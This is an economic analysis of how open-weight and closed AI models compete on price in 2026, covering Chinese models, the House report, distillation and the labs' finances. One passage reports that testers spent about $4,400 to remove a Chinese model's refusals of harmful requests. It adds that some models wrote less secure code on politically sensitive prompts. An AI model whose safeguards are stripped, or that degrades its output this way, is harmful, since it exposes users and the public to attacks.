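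In the example, Anthropic loses $375,000 a month in revenue but no longer pays to serve Lindy. The new host receives $37,500 a month. Lindy keeps the difference, minus what it pays for the engineers' time, and its customers gain only if it lowers its prices or improves the product. DeepSeek may receive nothing, because Lindy uses an American host, Atlas Cloud. Crivello would go back to Claude if Anthropic cut its prices, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek*.

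For some firms, the saving is too small to matter. Jon Gordner, whose start-up Comment.io makes a document editor for programmers and AI agents, told NPR that a cheaper model isn't worth it if his team then spends two or three weeks fixing its mistakes. He also pays less than list price for closed models by using subscriptions, which he believes the labs sell at a loss to attract customers.

### Prices and capability lags

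Open models' price advantage is smaller per task than per token, because they tend to use more tokens. The software blogger Alderson writes in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that hosted open models generally cost less than 10% of what the frontier labs charge per token. In August 2026, Alderson estimated that Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models cost 5 to 10 times as much per token as the best open models.

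In the available comparisons of whole tasks, open models cost about a fifth as much as Claude. In May 2026, running one standard set of tests cost $4,811 with Claude, $1,071 with DeepSeek and $948 with Moonshot's Kimi, according to CNBC figures in PixelMind AI's *Chinese Models Now Run 60% of OpenRouter Traffic*. 许 reports that in June, GLM 5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) scored within one percentage point of Claude Opus 4.8 on a test of AI agents, at about a fifth of the cost.

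American companies have since lowered some prices. In August, Meta charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens for Muse Spark 1.2, compared with $10 and $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Customers who let Meta train on their data paid $0.10 and $0.20.

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail the American frontier cluster around half a year, though people measure the lag in different ways:

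| Date | Estimated lag | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | about 7 months | Yusuf Mahmood, testifying to Congress |
| Summer 2026 | 6–9 months | Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution |
| July 2026 | 6–12 months | experts cited by NPR |

Mahmood et al. give a general figure, but the gap varies by type of work. Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 replaced Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for frontend coding (building the parts of a website that visitors see) within a day of K3's release in July, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). In September, however, no Chinese developer was in the top five of OpenRouter's ranking of overall capability, and only two, Zhipu and Moonshot, were in the top ten.

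American open-weight models are further behind. In August, those from Meta, Google and Nvidia trailed the Chinese ones on tests of coding, agents and general intelligence, according to Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026). Meta has since published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and runs on two desktop computers. Meta calls it the most capable American open-weight model so far, according to Patience's *Edition 15* (2026).

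Europe's best-known open-weight developer is the French company Mistral. No European model was among the ten most used on OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* in early December. Seven of the ten were Chinese and three were American. The only American open-weight model in the top ten, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, was available free.

### Why labs give models away, and who earns from them

Chinese labs can win users by giving their models away, even if those models can't yet match the best American ones. Luong describes a feedback loop in which people who adopt a model also improve it, which attracts more users. By March 2026, developers had published over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The Takshashila Institution compares the approach to that of Google and Facebook, which gave products away and earned money from advertising.

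It isn't clear that Chinese labs will earn enough this way. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds various commercial strategies whose long-term viability is uncertain. Two American congressional committees conclude that leading Chinese developers keep operating at a heavy loss with the help of state investment and subsidized computing power. But a UBS survey cited by Yicai Global found that most of them have gross margins of 20–40% and don't pay to boost adoption. Both findings can be true because gross margin excludes training costs.

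When an American host runs a Chinese model, much of what customers pay goes to the owners of the chips. Alderson cites the investor Gavin Baker, who expects that many contracts reserving chips at about $2 an hour will expire and that the owners will then seek about $4. A host that sells $3 worth of tokens per hour of chip time would earn $1 at the old rent and lose $1 at the new one, so it would have to charge more even if the model is free. Higher prices for open models would let closed labs charge more too, though closed labs also need chips.

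A buyer's distrust of Chinese models also raises what a closed lab can charge. In the earlier example, a firm valued a closed model at $50 a month and an open-weight rival at $45, and could get the rival for $2. The rival would leave the firm $43 ahead, so the closed lab could charge at most $7. If the rival is Chinese and the firm can't or won't use it, the firm's next choice might be an American open-weight model that it values at $35 and can get for $2. That would leave the firm only $33 ahead, so the closed lab could charge up to $17, or $10 more for the same model.

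Running a Chinese model on American servers keeps the user's data from the developer, but the model may still have weaknesses from its training. Customers in regulated industries seem more cautious about Chinese models than start-ups are. On LaunchLemonade, a platform for building AI agents for such industries, Claude and ChatGPT were still the most used models this summer, but GLM 5.2 was already in the top five.

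### The House chairs' report

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month joint investigation (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees warn that American businesses risk becoming dependent on Chinese AI. They compare the situation to that of Huawei and ZTE, Chinese companies whose cheap network equipment American carriers kept buying after official warnings. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment.

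House investigators examined three companies. Airbnb runs adapted Qwen models on American servers. The models power an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and they summarize 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The food delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a model from Moonshot. Its use of the Moonshot model became public only when an outside developer identified it. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation in roughly the first 20 of the House report's 50 pages that any of the three had broken the law.

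IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees they had paid nothing to Chinese developers. Their savings therefore add nothing to the developers' income, though their use may still help Chinese models become a standard. DoorDash's count of 25 model families includes any family whose computing costs reached $5,000, so it does not by itself show a large commitment.

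The comparison with Huawei is strongest on how hard the technology is to trace. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside another product, and the buyer may never learn where the model came from. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year on the leading site for open models.

The comparison is weaker on how hard a model is to replace. DoorDash estimates that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch almost immediately for most other uses. Lindy replaced its main model in weeks, though it checked the results carefully.

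The chairs are also worried about security. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. According to an American lab the committees cite, Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Testers spent an estimated $4,400 to reduce the share of harmful requests the Zhipu model refused from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. Anyone can remove safeguards from an American open-weight model in the same way, so the danger comes from publishing the weights as well as from who trained the model.

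The report's 12 recommendations include an effort to build competitive American open models and a requirement to list the AI models inside a product. The chairs would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from high-risk uses in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). These remain proposals. A competitive American open model would give users another cheap option, while the bans would lower security risks but cost affected firms some of their savings.

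Chinese commentators see the inquiry as protectionism. In *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, industry experts call the inquiry politically driven and warn that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. They have an interest in saying so, but costs would rise for any firm that had to return to a more expensive model. The committees acknowledge that American open models don't yet match the price and performance that buyers want.

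### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This can be much cheaper than discovering how to produce good answers from scratch.

In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six leading Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale, probably with their government's knowledge. The House chairs say the developers used fraudulent accounts and networks that hid their identity, and call the results "stolen intelligence". Mahmood had earlier told Congress that Chinese labs increasingly owed their successes to a state-backed campaign to take American technology.

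Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models to build competitors. The American complaint about the fake accounts is therefore stronger than the complaint about distillation itself.

The two sides also disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress comes from distillation. An unnamed American official told Reuters that it is the main reason the models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese labs also reportedly buy about $500 million worth of training data a year from American data-labelling firms. Kimi K3's lead over Fable 5 in one kind of programming is hard to explain by copying alone, though a single leaderboard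 is weak evidence.

Distillation benefits users immediately but may harm them later. Suppose a lab can train a model for $1 billion and expects to earn $200 million a month from it, after running costs, until a cheap rival catches up. If that takes 12 months, the lab earns $2.4 billion, which more than covers training. If distillation shortens the lead to four months, the lab earns $800 million and loses $200 million overall. Users get low prices eight months sooner, but labs that foresee this may invest less in the next model.

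### Tighter licences and withheld models

Alderson argues that open-weight licences are generally becoming stricter. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.6 requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Mistral has put conditions on some commercial uses. Alibaba increasingly offers new models first through its own paid service, and some versions only there. DeepSeek, however, has made its terms more permissive. The House chairs report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and see this as the start of an effort to make money from adoption.

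A change in licence can move value from users to developers even when the weights stay public. If a company saves $300,000 a month with an open model and the next version's licence requires a fee of $100,000 a month, the developer gets a third of the saving. The developer can't charge much more than the company would lose by keeping the old version or choosing another model.

Meta has alternated between open and closed releases. It kept the weights of Muse Spark private at first, then released Muse Spark Open in October. Three days before that release, it had introduced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it has kept closed. Patience points out that Meta makes no money directly from either.

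The Chinese government could also limit the supply of open-weight models, and has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. In July, Xi Jinping encouraged open-source AI in a speech at a conference in Shanghai, but also warned about how AI was advancing. The Jamestown Foundation sees signs of a system with different rules for different models (*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*). But Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3's full weights ten days after the speech, a day ahead of schedule. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have predicted a more closed Chinese system since January 2025, but open releases have continued.

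### What users would lose if the supply shrank

If a developer stops publishing new open-weight models, companies can keep running the ones they have already downloaded. Users would lose out later, as closed models improved and the free alternative stayed the same.

The firm in this example values a closed model at $50 and an open one at $45, and pays $2 for the open one. Suppose a year of progress raises the closed model's value to $80. The best open model is then worth $75 if open releases continue, but still $45 if they stop. The table assumes that only one closed lab is selling to the firm, and that the lab charges as much as it can without losing the firm as a customer.

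| | Best open model worth | Closed lab can charge | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $45 | $7 | $43 |
| In a year, open releases continue | $75 | $7 | $73 |
| In a year, open releases stop | $45 | $37 | $43 |

In the last row, the firm is no worse off than today, but the lab captures the whole $30 gain from progress. Across many customers, that could be a large sum, and nobody would see it as a price increase on an existing product. Alderson says he would pay ten times today's prices for AI without hesitation, and he thinks closed labs would try to capture that difference if open models disappeared. But his willingness to pay is weak evidence of what the average user would pay.

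Competition between closed labs would limit the loss. If OpenAI and Google both offered something worth $78 to the firm, each would have to undercut the other. But a few closed labs with high training costs might compete less fiercely than the dozens of hosts that can sell the same open model. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, expects American companies to respond to Chinese models by cutting prices or releasing good open models of their own.

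## How much of the value frontier labs keep

Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and both made an operating loss. Anthropic's figures come from a November amendment to its S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. Nolan (2026) reports them in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's figures come from a Wall Street Journal report on documents for investors. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) summarizes that report.

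| | Anthropic, Q2 | Anthropic, Q3 | OpenAI, Q2 | OpenAI, Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | +$2.2 billion | +$2.5 billion | −$10.1 billion | −$10.9 billion |
| Adjusted margin | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |

The adjusted results exclude employees' pay in shares and, at Anthropic, some charitable donations. Including these expenses turns Anthropic's $974 million profit into a $567 million loss. OpenAI's pay in shares was $2.6 billion in the third quarter, and including it raises the company's loss to about $13.5 billion. Anthropic's dollar amounts in the second row are revenue times margin.

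Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures aren't quite comparable. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for Claude through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of sales through some partners, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). If a customer paid $100 and the cloud company kept $20, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI $80, though each would receive $80.

Anthropic's net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but it is a poor measure of how the business performed. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares. As the company's value rose, the notes became worth more, and accountants record that increase as a loss.

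### Profit and producer surplus

Producer surplus doesn't subtract the cost of training the next model, so a lab can earn one and still report a loss. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter, but Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company, points out that this covers more than serving customers. If all of it had gone on serving them, the surplus before other costs would have been:

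$17.0 billion − $9.9 billion = $7.1 billion, or 42% of revenue

If only half of it had, the surplus would have been about $12 billion, or 71%. Customer support and the cloud companies' cut would lower both figures. Even so, Anthropic probably earned a producer surplus of several billion dollars in a quarter when it reported an operating loss.

Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, is the closest measure in company accounts of how much value a lab keeps. Before the public filing, PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin for the second quarter at about 44%. That now looks low, because Anthropic's entire computing bill for the quarter was 48% of revenue, leaving 52%. Galileo Research (2026) cites an estimate by chip analysts at SemiAnalysis that the margin on running Anthropic's models had risen from 38% to over 70%. Palazzolo, in *Why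 Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, highlights an even higher figure, but an 85% margin must exclude most of Anthropic's spending on computing.

Training costs account for much of the gap between surplus and profit. Leaked figures in *Private Company Research Note* put Anthropic's training costs at $4.1 billion in 2025, when its revenue was $4.6 billion. Galileo Research, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports projections that Anthropic's annual training costs will peak at about $30 billion and that OpenAI's will reach $121 billion in 2028. These leaks and forecasts are much weaker evidence than the S-1.

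The companies that supply computing power receive a lot of what users pay. OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Nearly half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, so Microsoft received more from OpenAI than OpenAI received from its customers. Anthropic's loss in the third quarter of 2026 came partly from $5 billion of computing power on short contracts, which the filing describes as significantly more expensive than long ones (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A discount of about 11% on that $5 billion would have let Anthropic break even.

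### Businesses, consumers and programmers

OpenAI gets about half of its revenue from businesses and half from consumers, while PitchBook estimates that Anthropic gets 80% of its annualized revenue from businesses. Sacra reports that 74% of Anthropic's revenue came from 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 over the past year, and $2.2 million on average. The other roughly 40 million customers spent an average of about $230.

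OpenAI earns very little from people who use ChatGPT for free. In August 2026, its advertising business was on course to bring in $1 billion a year (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users that month, so advertising came to less than a dollar a year per user.

By a rough estimate, Claude Code brought in about 13% of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026. Its sales were running at $2.5 billion a year by February, up from $1 billion in November, according to inter.capital. Anthropic's total revenue in the first quarter was $4.7 billion, an annual rate of $18.9 billion. Coding's total share was higher because other coding tools, such as Cursor, also buy access to Claude.

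Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 495 American business decision-makers in November 2025 and estimated that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on language models and 54% of the coding category, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If both are shares of spending, coding's share of Anthropic's business sales is 0.54 ÷ 0.40 = 1.35 times its share of the whole market. If half of all business spending on models goes to coding, which is roughly coding's share of tokens on OpenRouter, then coding makes up about two-thirds of Anthropic's business sales. If only a quarter does, coding makes up about one-third.

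Anthropic's revenue therefore seems to depend heavily on one kind of work. Revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) suggests that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products may be nearing saturation. But OpenAI's business revenue doubled in the third quarter, so customers may instead have taken some of their new spending to OpenAI.

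### Flagship prices in 2026

The price of a fixed level of capability fell quickly in 2026, but the price of Anthropic's best generally available model rose. In the spring, Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6. By August it was selling a more capable model, Fable 5, for $50, and OpenAI later listed GPT-6 Pro at the same price. Fable 5.1 also cost $50, but Fable 5.2 now costs $40. The Opus line has dropped to $20 with Opus 5.5.

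A customer who always bought the best Claude model therefore paid 60% more per token at the end of the year than in the spring, while one who stayed with Opus paid 20% less and got a better model.

Anthropic's S-1 gives a broader measure of price pressure. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 3.4% of the roughly $17.6 billion that third-quarter revenue would otherwise have been. At that pace, the reduction would be about 13% over a year, a much slower decline than that in average token prices on OpenRouter.

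OpenAI cut prices more aggressively, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) lists the cuts among the reasons the company regained momentum. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* thinks Anthropic can also keep growing if use of Claude rises faster than token prices fall. Revenue would then rise, but producer surplus might not, because Anthropic would have to pay to generate more tokens.

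### The ceiling on a frontier price

None of these accounts shows what the work is worth to the buyer, which also affects what a lab can charge. The earlier example, in which an open-weight rival kept a closed lab's price to $7, follows a general formula:

highest frontier price = open model's price + (value of the task with the frontier model − value with the open model)

Suppose a task is worth $100 to a firm if a frontier model does it and $90 if an open model does it, perhaps because the open model's version needs some corrections. The open model costs $2, so it would leave the firm $88 ahead. The lab can charge at most:

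$2 + ($100 − $90) = $12

The firm keeps at least $88 either way. If the lab spends $4 to run the model, its producer surplus on the task is at most $8.

As in the earlier example of a year's progress, the ceiling stays the same if both models improve equally. It moves when the firm's alternatives change:

| The firm's best alternative | Lab can charge at most | Firm keeps at least |
|---|---|---|
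| Open model worth $90, price $2 | $12 | $88 |
| Open model worth $60, price $2 (a wider gap) | $42 | $58 |
| None (open models vanish and there is only one lab) | $100 | $0 |
| Second lab's model worth $97, price $4 | $7 | $93 |

In the last row, the second lab has cut its price to what the model costs to run, and the firm does better than it would if its only alternative were an open model. Open models add nothing for the firm in that case, but they matter when the labs don't undercut each other. If the second lab kept its price at $30, the first could charge $33 without open models. With the $2 open model available, it still couldn't charge more than $12.

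Customers also differ in how much they gain from a better model. Suppose three firms would gain $1, $10 and $40 from using the frontier model instead of an open one that costs $2. The most they would pay for the frontier model is then $3, $12 and $42. Suppose also that the lab must set one price and that serving each firm costs it $2. It makes a profit of $40 by charging $42 and serving only the third firm, $20 by charging $12 and serving two firms, and $3 by charging $3 and serving all three. It therefore charges $42, and the other two firms use the open model. This could help explain why open models process most of the tokens on some platforms while closed models receive most of the spending. A lab can win back some of the other customers by selling several models at different prices. Anthropic's current prices run from $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5 to $40 for Fable 5.2.

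### Why competition may pass most of the value on

In *Three theses on AI value capture*, the economist Luis Garicano and his co-author Saa-Requejo expect the gap to stay small and competition to stay fierce. They contrast AI labs with social networks, which are much harder to leave. A firm can switch model suppliers by changing a setting, and it keeps the data it used to adapt the model. In the spring, the most-used Chinese model cost $1.15 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Opus 4.6.

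Their second point is that better models often add little because something else limits the work. A tax authority can already use AI to flag suspicious returns, but it has to justify every decision in law and defend it on appeal, and a better model barely helps with that. In the formula, the frontier model's value is then close to the open model's, so the lab can't charge much more than the open model's price.

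Even a lab that earns a surplus may not keep it, because a lab that stops spending falls behind. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a frontier model has risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They compare the labs to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI reinvested its earnings to stay ahead of its competitors and needed rescuing by 1980.

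They don't expect users to get all the value that the labs give up. Much of it may go to the makers of scarce chips, such as Nvidia and TSMC, which face far less competition than the labs do. Anthropic's accounts fit this prediction, since it spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on computing.

In the same quarter, customers moved readily between closed labs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes Anthropic's slower growth mainly to how good its models were compared with rivals'. Many users disliked several versions of Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Sacra likewise describes companies that use both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work between them after each release.

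Evidence from past innovations also supports this forecast. The economist William Nordhaus studied the American economy between 1948 and 2001 and estimated that innovators kept only a few per cent of the value they created, with most of the rest going to consumers. Consumer AI looks broadly similar so far. In the third quarter, OpenAI's consumer business was taking in about $20 billion a year worldwide, roughly a ninth of the $183 billion surplus that the Stanford survey found for American users of all chatbots.

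But Nordhaus's estimate is an average over many innovations and long periods, so inventors could still make large profits at first. Suppose an invention is worth $100 million a year for 30 years. If the inventor keeps 30% of that for two years and nothing once imitators arrive, it gets $60 million out of $3 billion, or 2%. A lab with a permanent lead could keep far more, while one with a six-month lead has to invent something new every six months to keep earning.

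### Why the best models may keep their pricing power

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that the best models will keep their pricing power in the workplace. Programmers' wages are a good reason to think so, because a cheaper model saves an employer nothing if paying programmers to fix its mistakes costs as much as the price difference. In the $12 example, about nine minutes of extra work at the median developer wage would use up the saving.

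Long tasks can also turn a small difference in quality into a large one. Suppose an agent has to get 50 steps right, and a single mistake makes the result worthless. A frontier model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 0.99^50 = 61% of attempts. An open model at 97% succeeds in 22%. If success is worth $100 and an attempt with the open model costs $2, the lab can charge up to about $41 per attempt. For a one-step task, the difference in value would be only $2, and the lab could charge up to $4.

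This argument is strongest for work that is expensive to check. If automatic tests could pick out a correct result, the firm could run the open model ten times for $20. If the attempts failed independently, at least one would succeed 91% of the time. The firm would come out $71 ahead on average, compared with $20 if it paid $41 for one attempt with the frontier model. Retrying would help less in practice, because a model that gets a problem wrong once is more likely to get it wrong again. Still, the frontier premium may be safer in legal advice, where mistakes can go unnoticed for years, than in code with good tests.

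Business customers have been willing to spend more. The number paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* treats an earlier jump in million-dollar customers as a sign of pricing power, though customers can also spend more because they use more. Prices are better evidence, because Anthropic doubled the price of its top model while good open models cost less than a tenth as much per token, and its revenue kept growing.

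A lab can also make it harder for customers to leave. Anthropic now runs agents for its customers and connects Claude to their files and software, so switching to another lab takes more than changing a setting. But this strategy puts Anthropic in competition with companies that buy its models. Spellbook, which makes a contract-review tool, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product, according to Sacra.

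The lead could also grow if AI does more of the work of building the next model. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, this is Anthropic's core business plan, and Anthropic warns that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A lab whose models speed up its own research could open a gap like the one in the table's second row. But several labs are trying to do this, and they will still compete with each other if they succeed at about the same pace.

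Anthropic is counting on strong future sales to cover about $895 billion in commitments, mostly for computing. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, which is about a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts $630 billion in deals in the first version of the filing and notes that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of that amount. If prices fall faster than use grows, customers will gain, but Anthropic will still owe the money.

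### Why developers release weights

Both forecasts depend on a supply of good open models, and developers can change how much they release. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model this choice in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. An established developer sets a fee and decides how open to make its model. A customer, such as a company building a medical assistant, adapts the model for its users. A rival later offers another model. Openness makes the first model easier to adapt, but it can also make the rival's model easier to use. The customer also learns to get more out of the first model by using it, which is a reason to stay with that model.

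The developer's best choice depends on how strong that learning is. When it is weak, the developer opens the model fully and charges a high fee. When it is moderate, the developer restricts openness to stop the customer from leaving. When it is strong, the developer charges a low fee so that the customer uses the model a lot and gains enough experience to stay even if the model is more open.

A law requiring full openness could therefore hurt users, because the developer might give up the low-fee strategy and charge more from the start. If the higher fee cost users $30 in the first period and easier switching saved them $20 in the second, they would be $10 worse off. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap, and it can disappear if experience with one model carries over to another. Subsidies can also leave customers paying more. A subsidy of $1 per use might lead the developer to raise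 its fee by $1.20, so that the customer pays 20 cents more. The economic model shows that these outcomes are possible, but not how common they are.

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, use Hugging Face data to estimate what developers gain from openness. They find, in preliminary results, that the immediate benefits cover less than half of the immediate costs from lost sales and help to rivals. Developers have to recover the rest later, and Jamison and Yu attribute that recovery to the feedback loop described earlier, in which outside developers' adaptations help improve the next version.

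They don't observe those later benefits directly. They assume that developers choose the most profitable level of openness, set the costs to match what developers did, and infer how large the later benefits must be. In this calculation, a developer that released weights for prestige, or because its government encouraged it, would look as if it expected large future profits.

Jamison and Yu also cite research by Habibi suggesting that developers have less reason to publish a model as its quality approaches the frontier. Meta's decision to publish Muse Spark but not the stronger Muse Wonder fits that pattern. If other developers do the same, open models will continue to limit the price of ordinary work but will do less to limit what labs charge for the hardest tasks.
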